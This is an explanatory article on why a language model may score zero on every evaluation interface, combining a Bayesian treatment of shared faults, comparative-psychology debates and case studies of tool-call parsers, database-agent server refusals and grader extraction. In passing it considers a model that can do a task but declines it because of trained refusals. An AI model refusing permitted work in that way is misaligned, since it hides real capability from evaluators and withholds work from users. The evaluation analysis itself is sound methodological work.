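# When a model fails on every measurement interface: incapability or a flawed measurement panel

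## What it means to fail on every interface

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. The system is usually a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Evaluators give the model tasks and score its output. Developers and governments use these scores to judge what a model is good for and what harm it could do, so a score of zero matters, and people tend to take it to mean that the model cannot do the task.

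One test is rarely enough to support that reading, so a careful evaluator will ask the question in several ways. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model, called the target model, can find the faulty line in a short computer program. The evaluator writes 100 programs and tests the model on them in five ways, called interfaces. The figures below are invented.

| Interface | What the evaluator records | What counts as success | Score above chance |
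|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A letter standing for one of four line numbers | The letter matches the answer key | 0 |
| Free text | A sentence that gives a line number | The number matches the key | 0 |
| Tool calls | A request to replace a numbered line | The program then passes its tests | 0 |
| Log-probabilities | The probability that the model assigns to each of four line numbers | The right number has the highest probability | 0 |
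| Internal probe | The model's internal activity, from which a small separate program predicts the line | The prediction matches the key | 0 |

A score of zero means performance at chance level. In the first row, where items have four options, that is about 25 right out of 100. A raw score of 0 out of 100 would be stranger, because a guesser has less than one chance in a trillion of missing every item. It would suggest a fault in the scoring or a model that systematically picks wrong answers.

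Four different situations could produce this table. First, the model may lack the capability. Second, it may have the capability, but the interfaces lose or block it. Perhaps the software strips the line breaks out of every program, so that "line 14" no longer refers to anything. Third, the task may be impossible to pass. If the tests fail because a software library is missing, no edit to any line will help, and the line that the answer key gives as faulty is arbitrary. Fourth, the model may be able to do the task but not do it, for instance because it was trained to decline requests that look like a search for security holes. The last two rows make this explanation less plausible, since neither needs an answer from the model, but they do not exclude it. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a model may be able to solve only a third of the items and fail those too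 because of a fault in the software.

### From prompt to score

A correct answer can be lost between the model and the score. Suppose the model has found the fault in one item from the third row. The harness is all the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and executes its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus this harness. The harness first builds a prompt containing the program, the instructions, a description of the available tools, and the special markers that the model learned in training to separate a user's turn from its own. The model then generates text until it produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The text includes a request to replace line 14, written in some notation. A parser, which is a small program that searches for requests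 in the notations it recognises, extracts the request, and the harness edits the file and runs the tests. A grader records 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they didn't, and the score is the average over all items.

Each link works only on what the previous link passed to it. If the parser does not recognise the notation, the harness has nothing to execute, the file stays as it was, the tests fail, and the grader correctly records a failure. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, accepts several notations and tries them in a fixed order until one yields a request. If none does, it records an empty list of tool calls, and the item is scored as an omitted call, even though the model may have written a valid call in a notation that nobody had anticipated. Such losses can be nearly total. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), one model's tool-call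 score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 when only the prompt template and the parser changed.

An interface is the complete route from the model to a recorded result, including the prompt format, permitted outputs, parser, tools, budget and grader. Two interfaces may differ in only one of these parts. A measurement panel is the set of interfaces through which an evaluator tests a model for one capability, and the five rows above are one panel. In the last two rows, the evaluator reads numbers directly from the model, bypassing the parser and the harness. These rows still depend on the same programs, prompt-building software and answer key as the other three, so a shared fault such as stripped line breaks would spoil all five.

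### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have faced this problem for decades. They address it mainly by distinguishing competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction into linguistics in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to machines. A native speaker of English will occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" and will get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. The speaker knows the grammar in both cases, but memory or attention failed. The same speaker also fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin, this time because they don't know the language. An observer who records only "did not understand" can't distinguish the failure on the nested sentence from the failure on the Mandarin one.

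Changing the test can show whether a failure comes from incapability or from the way it was measured. Babies drop their toys as if unaware that they will fall, which could mean that they know nothing about falling objects or that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore used a test that didn't depend on hand control. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing beneath it, and the infants stared measurably longer at the floating one. Firestone takes this to mean that they had the knowledge all along. Changing the test had a different result for Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee may be unable to speak English merely because of its vocal tract, so Nim's trainers raised him among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because he still failed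 after the obvious obstacle was removed, the claim that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language became more credible.

Firestone's machine example resembles Nim more than the infants. Kim and colleagues had trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone finds few superficial explanations for this failure. The networks had only two labels to choose from, but so did people. The images were very simple and not obviously tailored to human vision, and ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. Firestone grants that a more accommodating test might still bring out the ability. These networks date from 2018 and have little to do with today's language models, but the same reasoning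 applies. A failure is stronger evidence of incapability when it persists after researchers have removed the likely obstacles.

The distinction between performance and competence applies less obviously to language models than to people, since models don't get nervous and may not have knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, address this by defining both terms without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard "under fair testing conditions". A system can perform well without competence or perform badly despite having it, just as a student can pass by cheating without knowing the material, or know it and fail out of anxiety.

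Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote "ideal conditions" in the preprint and changed this to "fair conditions" in the published version. According to a footnote there, a system under ideal conditions might succeed by luck, for example because the correct answers happen to be very common tokens. Conditions are fair when auxiliary factors, meaning anything that affects the result but is not part of the competence, do not impede the mechanisms behind the competence. This definition is sensible but awkward to apply, since an evaluator who wants to certify that the conditions were fair must already have a good idea of what impedes this particular model.

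Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two opposite errors. Anthropomorphic bias credits a model with too much by attributing human qualities to it without justification, while anthropocentric bias credits it with too little by holding it to human standards without justification. van Duijn and colleagues draw the same contrast, and give the example of a base model (one without the later training that makes a model answer questions) that cannot reply in the format a test requires but may still assign the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers guard well against the first error but badly against the second, asking whether a model that succeeds has memorised the answers but taking failures at face value. They do not count papers to support this claim, but their logical point does not depend on such a count.

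Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking that a failure on a test of some competence may have an auxiliary cause. They distinguish three kinds of cause. The test may demand something beyond the competence, it may allow the model too little computation, or one process inside the network may interfere with another. They illustrate the third with small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can form a general mechanism for adding while answers it memorised earlier in training still cause errors on new problems, until further training removes them. One could object that a competence so easily overridden is merely fragile. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the general mechanism is separable from the interfering one, and that researchers can isolate its function. This answer works for a small network whose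 internals researchers have analysed. For a large model and a table of behavioural scores, the argument shows that a failure can have an auxiliary cause, but not how often it does.

### Capability under stated conditions

The claim "the model can find the faulty line" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the model may run the program, how much text it may generate before answering, how many attempts it gets, or whether it sees worked examples first. Changing any of these conditions can turn a failure into a success without changing the model.

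The amount of computation a model is allowed is the clearest example of how an evaluator's choice of setting can change the verdict. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that refines its internal state over a variable number of steps before it produces a word. In their example, someone putting glow sticks into jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what that was. After a few steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is only one sentence, so it proves little about reasoning in general.

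The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that solves a task on 2 per cent of independent attempts will nearly always fail a single trial, but has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred. Whether that counts as being able to do the task depends on whether anyone can recognise the successful attempt. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a capacity absent from the bare model may appear in the system once a harness of tools and other software is in place. Explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, into reasonable play. An evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about the model or about the model with its harness. If the prompt contains the answer, success is no evidence that either can do the task.

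*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) builds some of this into a formal definition. A capability is present in a model M if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \;\geq\; \tau$$

Here Q is a distribution of questions, P is a distribution of prompts suited to the model, m is a measure of success, and τ is a baseline. The average success must stay significantly above the baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (direct adjustment of the model's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

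Using an average in this formula can affect whether a capability counts as present. If an evaluator tries ten prompt templates, and one gives 80 per cent success while the other nine give none, the mean is 8 per cent. Against a baseline of 10 per cent, the formula counts the capability as absent, although anyone who happens on the right template will succeed four times in five. The average seems right for a customer who needs reliable service, but an evaluator who worries about misuse should care more about the best template, because a determined user will look for it. Two evaluators with the same results could therefore disagree about the capability.

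*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. One failed item may come from an unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a parsing problem, so it counts as an observation and not yet as a diagnosis. Aggregation deals with such accidents but doesn't protect against a fault that is present every time. Stripped line breaks, for example, could produce zeros as consistently as a real incapacity would.

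A sceptic may object that if a model has failed through every interface anyone has tried, the claim that it still has the capability looks unfalsifiable, because anyone defending it can always blame the test.

The claim that a model has a capability despite failing on every interface tried is meaningful because it implies results on interfaces not yet tried. For the programs without line breaks, an evaluator could add a sixth interface that asks the model to copy out the faulty statement instead of giving its number. If the model lacks the capability, it should score zero again. If it can find faults and the line numbers were the obstacle, it should now succeed, on fresh programs as well as the old ones. The second explanation also implies that a different model, already known to find such faults, would score zero on the original five interfaces (evaluators call such a run a positive control).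 Both predictions could turn out to be wrong. Similarly, the claim that infants know about gravity had content before the first puppet show, because it implied where they would look. The sceptic's complaint is fair when an evaluator says the model might still have the capability but cannot name any interface on which it would succeed.

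## How much a failure on every interface proves

Failing all five interfaces is strong evidence that a model is incapable if a capable model would almost never do the same, but weak evidence if a capable model would do so one time in three.

How much a failure on every interface proves depends on two quantities. The first is the sensitivity $s_i$ of interface *i*, which is the probability that it registers success when the model has the capability. The second is the probability $c$ that a shared fault, such as the missing line breaks, makes every interface fail regardless of what the model can do.

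A capable model can fail the whole panel in two ways. With probability $c$ there is a shared fault, and failure is certain. With probability $1-c$ there is none, and then every interface has to miss the capability separately, which interface *i* does with probability $1-s_i$. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, so

$$P(\text{all fail} \mid \text{capable}) \;=\; c + (1-c)\prod_{i}(1-s_i)$$

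Call this number $L$. An incapable model fails with or without a fault, so the corresponding probability for it is 1. (A real one will occasionally get lucky, but scores count only what lies above chance, so this changes little.) If the evaluator gave the model a probability $p$ of being capable before testing, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{all fail}) \;=\; \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)}$$

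The failures multiply the odds that the model is capable by $L$, which is never smaller than $c$, however many failures there are.

### Five interfaces and one shared fault

The table shows the probability that the model is capable after it has failed on every interface, assuming the evaluator begins undecided ($p = 0.5$) and each interface has a sensitivity of 0.7. The numbers are an illustrative calculation and don't come from any published evaluation.

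| Interfaces failed | No shared fault (c = 0) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

If the interfaces cannot share a fault, five failures nearly settle the question, because a capable model would fail all five with probability $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 400. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared fault, the same five failures leave a 9.3 per cent probability that the model is capable, and failures on more interfaces could not lower it below 9.1 per cent. Failures on two interfaces that cannot share a fault are therefore stronger evidence of incapability than failures on any number of interfaces with a 10 per cent chance of a shared fault.

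A sixth interface can still help if it doesn't share the fault of the first five. If it does share the fault, failing it too lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 9.3 to 9.1 per cent. If it has the same sensitivity of 0.7 but its own tasks, answer key and software, failing it lowers the probability to 3.0 per cent. Beyond a few interfaces, then, it matters more that a new interface is independent than that there is one more of them. This is hard in practice because the easiest way to add an interface is to reuse most of an old one.

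The formula also helps an evaluator decide where to look for an error. If the model in the example can do the task, a shared fault is responsible for the five zeros in about 98 cases out of 100, because otherwise all five interfaces would have to miss the ability separately. An evaluator who doubts the result should therefore look for a fault in whatever the five interfaces have in common before writing a sixth prompt. Real examples of shared faults include parsers that discard correct answers and tasks that nobody could pass.

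Most of the formula's simplifications make the failures look more conclusive than they are. For example, it assumes that a fault affects every interface or none, but a bad parser might affect three of five. If those three miss the capability only because of the parser, they always miss it together and count as one interface. The panel then has effectively three independent interfaces, and the probability that the model is capable is 2.6 per cent even with $c = 0$, eleven times the figure for five.

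The sensitivities are also guesses. An evaluator may have measured 0.7 on older models and not know whether it holds for a new one. If the sensitivity is only 0.3 on every interface, five failures leave a probability of about 14 per cent that the model is capable, again with no shared fault. This uncertainty can also act as a shared fault. If the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that all five interfaces have a sensitivity of 0.7 for this model and a 10 per cent chance that all five have a sensitivity of zero, the result is the same as in the column for $c = 0.1$. A trained refusal that affects every interface would have the same effect.

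The starting probability matters too. An evaluator who was 90 per cent sure that the model could do the task, perhaps because a slightly weaker model can, should still be about 48 per cent sure after five failures with $c = 0.1$. One who started at 10 per cent should end at about 1 per cent. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about what the same failures show, though each can identify which of the other's numbers they think is wrong.

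The hardest number to obtain is $c$. It can't be estimated from a table of zeros alone, so any estimate has to come from another source, such as past results from similar panels or a positive control.

### What repeated trials add

Evaluators often respond to a failure by running more trials. Suppose a model makes 100 independent attempts through one interface and never succeeds. If its true success rate is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^{100}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $r$ is about 0.03. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3 per cent. When every trial fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 1,000 failures lower it to about 0.3 per cent.

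This holds for interfaces where guessing never works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest would still score no better than chance about 7 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice test therefore rules out much less with the same number of items.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one prompt 100 times with random sampling switched off is essentially one trial. Sampling 100 answers to one item gives a bound for that item but little information about the others. If the claim is about faulty programs in general, the evaluator needs 100 different programs that don't all come from one template.

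In the formula, more trials raise the sensitivity of an interface. For the model described earlier that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, going from one trial to a hundred raises the sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.87. For a capability that appears rarely, this gain may matter more than anything else the evaluator could do. But more trials don't change $c$. If the software strips the line breaks from every program, 10,000 trials will all fail, and the bound will be 0.03 per cent. That bound is correct for success through that interface, but it doesn't limit how often the model would succeed with the line breaks in place.

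### Goldfish, rats and the untried condition

Comparative psychologists, who compare the behaviour of different species, have to interpret the same kind of failure. If rats solve a problem and goldfish fail it, the goldfish may lack some intellectual capacity, but they may also be less hungry, see the signals poorly or find the response physically hard. Psychologists call such factors contextual variables. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, points out that the experimenter can't simply equate these variables across species, because it makes no sense to ask whether a fish and a rat are equally hungry.

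The psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed systematic variation as a way round this. The experimenter varies hunger instead of equating it. If the fish fail at every level of food deprivation and rats succeed across a wide range of levels, hunger probably isn't the explanation. The experimenter then does the same for the type of reward, the signals and the response, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left. Abramson (2023) still teaches the method in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*. It is slow, and Macphail says researchers have rarely used it, usually assuming that the variations would make no difference.

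Bitterman (1965), in *The Evolution of Intelligence*, claimed that the intelligence of animals from fish to monkey differed in kind and not only in degree, although Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, warned that such differences are harder to establish than they look. One of his main examples of a difference in kind was how animals react when a reward shrinks. Rats that have run down an alley for a large reward and then find a small one slow down until they run more slowly than rats that have only ever had the small one. When Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward of goldfish from 40 worms to 4, the fish didn't slow down at all. Bitterman explained this by proposing that rats form expectations about the reward and fish don't. He thought fish learned only links between a stimulus and a response, not links between stimuli.

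His own later experiment refuted that explanation. Goldfish learned to nose a target that showed a line on a coloured background, for example a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Some then learned which line, shown alone, brought food, and finally which colour did. They learned the colour task faster when the rewarded colour had previously appeared with the rewarded line, so they must have linked the line with the colour. A test of a different design had revealed a capacity that the earlier experiments missed, much as the independent sixth interface would in the example.

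The goldfish still failed to slow down after a cut in reward, and Macphail and Bitterman disagreed about what this meant. Macphail noted that rats don't always slow down either. When the experimenter weakens a sugar solution, the effect doesn't appear in how fast rats run down a runway, though it does appear in how much they drink. A failure in goldfish might therefore reflect the choice of reward or measure. Bitterman replied that he and others had already varied both, using pellets, live worms and liquid foods, and measuring how fast the fish started, swam, entered the goal and struck a target. Toads and painted turtles gave results like the goldfish's, whereas monkeys, chimpanzees and marsupials slowed down as rats do. Bitterman found it at least as plausible that the mechanism had evolved in a common ancestor of birds and mammals.

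Macphail in effect answered that the experiments shared a fault. Goldfish may be poor at telling apart the after-effects of different food rewards, which would spoil every experiment that depends on a change of reward, whatever the fish had to do to get it. He cited independent evidence of this insensitivity, but admitted that the number of rewards already tried counted against his account. That concession seems fair to me, since each new kind of reward tried makes it less likely that the trouble lies in the reward.

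Macphail used arguments of this kind against every claimed difference. He concluded that nobody had yet shown any difference in intellect among nonhuman vertebrates, and that psychologists should assume there is none until somebody does. His best case came from pigeons, which had done worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal must remember which arms it has already emptied of food. He had advised against drawing conclusions from that result. Another team then changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats. Macphail called the changes minor, but Timothy Johnston, a psychologist replying in the same issue of the journal, objected that they included specially graduated and extended training.

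Edmund Fantino, another of these critics, couldn't see what data would ever justify rejecting the assumption that species are equal if an unknown contextual variable can always explain a failure. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss made the same complaint more sharply. They wrote that defenders of equality respond to a species' repeated failures by saying that nobody has tried the most salient stimulus or the most tempting reward. If the species finally succeeds, the defenders conclude that it had the capacity all along, although the new conditions may have let it compensate for a capacity it lacks. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is broadly sympathetic to Macphail, still accepts that his hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because researchers may never be sure that the conditions suit the species.

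Macphail replied that one can always appeal to some unknown variable, but that the claimed differences had usually been dismissed because a later experiment showed that they vanished. He also accepted one difference, between humans and all other animals, because no plausible change of conditions would teach a dolphin differential calculus. He therefore treated some failures as good evidence of incapacity without having excluded every untried condition. The same must hold for an evaluator, who can find incapability probable without having proved it.

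The formula supports this reply, but Fantino is right that finite testing never brings the probability to zero, since whatever the tried conditions have in common remains in $c$. The larger $c$ is, the stronger the objection. For the undecided evaluator, unlimited varied testing leaves a probability of 1 per cent if $c$ is 0.01, 9 per cent if it is 0.1, and 33 per cent if it is 0.5. The possibility of an untried condition doesn't establish how large $c$ is.

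A record of reversals like Macphail's could help estimate $c$. If later tests had overturned one in five well-supported claims of incapacity, and researchers had begun undecided in those cases, $c$ would be about 0.25, much too high for consistent failure to settle the matter. Macphail gives no such count, and the published record would probably distort it. Thomas writes in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* that journals are reluctant to publish failures, and that one journal rejected a negative result of his for reasons unrelated to the study's methods. If so, the literature contains too many reversals relative to the failures that nobody managed to reverse.

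Thomas's rejected experiment also shows how to reduce $c$ by design. He gave rats 300 problems, each with five trials, in which they had to choose the odd item out. The rats soon did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, but they stayed at chance on the first, where only a grasp of oddity could help. The apparatus, food and required movements were the same in both trials, so Thomas concluded that none of them could explain the failure. Macphail was not fully persuaded. He argued that a condition can interfere with one task but not another, and that the rats may have attended to which item brought food because that strategy worked well enough from the second trial on. He suggested giving only one trial with each set of items, so that nothing except oddity would help, and said that failure there would significantly strengthen the case against the rats. This would test for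 a fault that affects only the first trial, which Thomas's comparison between trials could not rule out.

Psychologists still disagree about Macphail's broader claim. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from studies of birds that intelligence varies between species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) finds that species differ in degree but not in kind, mainly in how far an experimenter has to accommodate them before they succeed. On that view, the failures remain informative even after someone finds a test that works. A model that finds faulty lines through only one of twenty interfaces has shown that it can do the task, but it still differs from a model that finds them through all twenty.

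## Correct outputs lost between the model and the score

A disagreement about notation is enough to produce a shared fault. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wenbo Wang and Di Sang measured one in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). They ran it on vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests to it. vLLM's documentation recommends a call format named Hermes for the whole Qwen2.5 family, so they began with that. A correct call then disappears in five steps:

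1. The chat template, the fixed text in which vLLM wraps each request, lists the available tools and asks the model to put every call between a pair of tags.
2. The model writes a correct call in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, but puts it in an ordinary code block without the tags.
3. The Hermes parser searches for the opening tag, doesn't find it, and passes the whole reply on as plain text.
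4. The server returns the reply with a status code that means success and an empty list of tool calls.
5. The benchmark has no call to check and records a failure.

No program reports an error, and the log looks just like that of a model that answered without using a tool. A vLLM user had reported the mismatch in January 2026 and asked for a dedicated parser, but the project closed the request as not planned. Wang and Sang's contribution is therefore to measure how large the fault's effect is, and they don't claim to have discovered it.

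### One fault in two components

Wang and Sang used two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool use. Each item in simple_python needs one correct function call, while multi_turn_base requires the model to complete a longer task by operating, for example, a file system or a trading account. With the documented Hermes setup, the official score was 0.00 on both. They then switched to an adapter written for this model, meaning a matching template and parser, without changing the weights, test cases or scorer. The score rose to 0.96 on simple_python but only to 0.19 on multi_turn_base.

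The adapter replaces two components, so they also tried each replacement separately. The table gives the number of first requests, out of 200, from which the parser extracted a call.

| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

Under the documented template, the model writes its calls in a code block, which neither parser accepts. The dedicated template's worked examples use a different tag, which the model mostly copies but only the dedicated parser recognises. An engineer who replaced only the parser, then only the template, would get a score of zero both times and might reasonably conclude that neither was to blame. Bitterman's systematic variation would also miss this fault because it changes one condition at a time.

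The new template changed what the model read, and its examples might have helped the model write better calls, so the table doesn't show that the original calls were correct. Wang and Sang therefore checked the 100 stored replies from the failed simple_python run. They wrote an extractor that takes any valid JSON call it finds, without access to the answer key and without repairing broken JSON. It recovered 97 calls, and 92 of them passed the official checker. To test the procedure, they also ran the stored replies from the successful run through the checker offline and got the same 96 successes as before. So at least 92 of the 100 replies behind the score of 0.00 contained a correct answer.

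Wang and Sang also reran vLLM's Hermes extractor on 4,254 different stored first replies from all their experiments and found none that it had wrongly rejected. The parser meets its specification, so testing it in isolation would reveal no fault.

They could not replay the multi-turn tasks. If the first call had gone through, the model would have seen a result and written something different next, and the stored text doesn't include that continuation. The only evidence for these tasks is therefore the new run, in which calls ran in 98 of the 100 tasks but only 19 tasks succeeded. The original score of zero was wrong, but the model still failed most of the tasks after the repair.

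On τ-bench, a benchmark in which the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop, the same repair raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636. The number of solved tasks only rose from 7 to 10 out of 115, a difference that could easily be chance. Before the repair, the model solved seven tasks without a single working call, so a score slightly above zero doesn't prove that an interface works. The benchmark grades the final state of the shop's records, and these seven tasks presumably required no changes to them.

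### Different causes of the same zero

The loss can grow as models improve. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and one tool that runs tests on a program. They counted the tool calls the server recorded and used a text pattern to find replies containing a call the server had not recorded. They did the same for Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general-purpose version, with the same template and parser.

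| Parameters | Coder: recorded | Coder: missed | Instruct: recorded | Instruct: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 billion | 0 | 4 | 11 | 56 |
| 7 billion | 0 | 21 | 63 | 21 |
| 14 billion | 0 | 36 | 77 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 0 | 80 | 88 | 8 |

A developer who tracked only recorded calls would see zero for every Coder model, although the largest model attempted a call on most problems. The counts of attempted calls are rough. Human annotators checked 40 flagged replies and found that 36 contained a call, which would lower the largest model's count from 80 per 100 to about 72 if the pattern used to flag replies is equally accurate at that size. The counts may also miss some calls because the stored replies stop at 4,000 characters. Attempted calls still rose with model size in a repeat with 300 randomly chosen problems, which gave 81 per 100 for the largest model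 and 30 for the middle one, compared with 80 and 21 originally.

For comparison, Wang and Sang ran four sizes of Qwen3, a later family whose own call format matches Hermes. They had predicted that the server would record at least some calls at every size. It recorded 86, 44, 70 and 97 per 100, and missed at most two at any size. This fits the explanation that the format mismatch causes the loss, but it isn't a clean test, because the model family changed along with the format and the largest Qwen3 model had only eight billion parameters.

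The smallest and largest Coder models both have a recorded count of zero, for different reasons. The 32-billion model wrote calls that the parser ignored, while the 1.5-billion model wrote none that matched the parser's pattern. When a stricter prompt required the smaller model to use the tool, a more tolerant parser recovered 52 calls, but none of them named the testing tool. The model had instead tried to call the function that the problem asked it to write, so no parser could have made those calls valid. Under the stricter prompt, the number of problems solved also fell from 31 to 15, while the recorded calls stayed at zero. Wang and Sang no longer have the exact wording of that prompt, so nobody can repeat the run exactly. Telling a model more firmly to use its tools is the easiest response to a count of zero, but here it made the model look both unwilling and incapable.

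A repair may also work for one model but fail for another in the same family. The dedicated adapter recovered 84 calls in 100 from the 7-billion-parameter model but only one from the 3-billion-parameter model, which did not follow the examples in the template.

Wang and Sang therefore make a forced-call check before interpreting a zero, wherever the server allows it. They send a request with a setting that requires the server to return a tool call, and check whether it returns one with the right name and readable arguments. If the check fails, a zero on ordinary requests means very little. Passing shows that the server can return a call from this model, but the ordinary parser may still be at fault, because forced calls don't necessarily pass through it. When they tried to add Granite, another family of models, it produced no calls with either the Hermes parser or Granite's own, and they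 treated the result as uninformative.

### What the repair did not improve

The same mismatch can disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, the training program strengthens the behavior that earns rewards as a model attempts tasks. A model whose calls never run can't learn from their results. Wang and Sang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B twice for 150 steps, changing only the parser. With the mismatched parser, 8,689 outputs looked like calls, but the training program executed only 10. With the matching parser, it executed 16,844 calls.

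This made no measurable difference to what the model could do afterwards. On 542 problems kept out of training, the model with the broken parser solved 430 both before and after training, and the model with the working parser went from 430 to 427. That test ran the model's code automatically and showed it the outcome. Wang and Sang later added a test in which the model had to call the tool itself. Both trained versions solved 248 problems each, and the untrained one solved 239. The experiment had one run per condition and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so longer training might still show a benefit. Still, executed calls increased a thousandfold with no detectable gain in success, so an evaluator who reported that increase as an improvement in capability would be mistaken.

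### Calls that the server refuses

Even when a parser recognises a call, the server may refuse it. Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues studied such losses in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), using LibreDB Studio, an open-source database program they contribute to. Its agent mode lets a model read a database and file a report in which every claim must cite a result from the same run. Over eleven days they made 8,199 runs with 39 open-weight models on their own machine and one hosted model. The server refused 14,008 calls, 69 per cent of which were attempts to file the report.

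They then sorted 2,100 failed runs by asking a series of questions. If the run hit a time or turn limit, they called the loss "clock". If it didn't, but the model never used a tool, they called it "capability". If the model filed a report and the program's verifier found it inadequate, they called it "verification". They called the loss "transport" in the remaining runs, which had used tools and had time left but never delivered anything. The order of the questions affects the result, because some runs timed out without using a tool.

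| Class | Share if time limits come first | Share if tool use comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Clock | 25.8% | 18.8% |
| Verification | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Capability | 17.3% | 24.3% |

The columns differ by 147 runs, although the paper's text puts the overlap at 231. Bozoğlan and colleagues put time limits first because nearly all the overlapping runs had produced no text, which looks more like a stalled machine than a model that declined to act. They had good reason to suspect the machine, because one three-billion-parameter model had timed out on all five of its planning runs. The software had been reserving memory for the longest input each model could accept, and once they capped this, the model passed all five. The shares in the table date from before the cap.

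Bozoğlan and colleagues base their case on the finding that the model had used at least one tool in 1,590 of the 2,100 failed runs, or 76 per cent. When they resampled the set of models, such runs were still the majority of failures in 99.7 per cent of resamples, but transport was still the largest class in only 74.5 per cent.

However, a model that used one tool to read a table and then could not work out what to do next would still count as a transport loss, so the classes show where runs ended, not what the model had worked out. The contents of the refused calls are better evidence, but for the first ten days the program's log kept only the reason for each refusal. When Bozoğlan and colleagues recorded the contents for a few runs, they found four refused calls in which one model proposed a database index. Each call held the right statement, reason and evidence, but in the wrong fields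 or the wrong form, and each time the server replied that three fields were missing. In another case, the server required a field called "presentation" for one tool, told the model to remove it for a related tool, and failed the run because the field was absent.

They also read 69 final messages and found that 27 contained a complete tool call written as ordinary text. None of the 27 was valid JSON, in 24 cases because of the same extra closing bracket. Whether that bracket counts as the model's failure depends on the claim being tested. It is evidence against the claim that the model can operate this program unaided, but almost no evidence of whether the model understood the database. ToolFailBench, another benchmark, counts a call written as plain text as a call the model skipped, and in its results far more models fail to use tools than fail afterwards. Part of the disagreement between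 the two studies therefore comes from how they classify these calls.

Bozoğlan and colleagues made five changes to the server. It now recognises calls written as text, infers the type of a proposed change from the database statement, and accepts a misnamed field or a single item in place of a list when the meaning is unambiguous. It also corrects near-miss names in simple calls and no longer tells models to delete a field belonging to another tool. The models and prompts stayed the same. Out of 30 runs each, Cogito 8B's successes rose from 0 to 21, GLM-4's from 0 to 16 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 10 to 24. Three other models gained between six and eight successes, one of them out of 28 runs.

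This before-and-after comparison had no control group. The six models had all scored low, so some would probably have done better on a second try anyway. For three of them, the earlier figures also mixed results from different days and settings. Luck can't plausibly explain a rise from 0 to 21, but something other than the five changes might have contributed. Recognizing calls written as text, tested separately on four sets of five runs, changed the results by +1, 0, 0 and −1, so the gains more likely came from tolerating misplaced fields.

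### Losses in the grader

Some correct answers are lost when the grader extracts the final answer from the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once, then scored the stored text with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.37 per cent, and taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87 per cent. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign, gave 54.59 per cent because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

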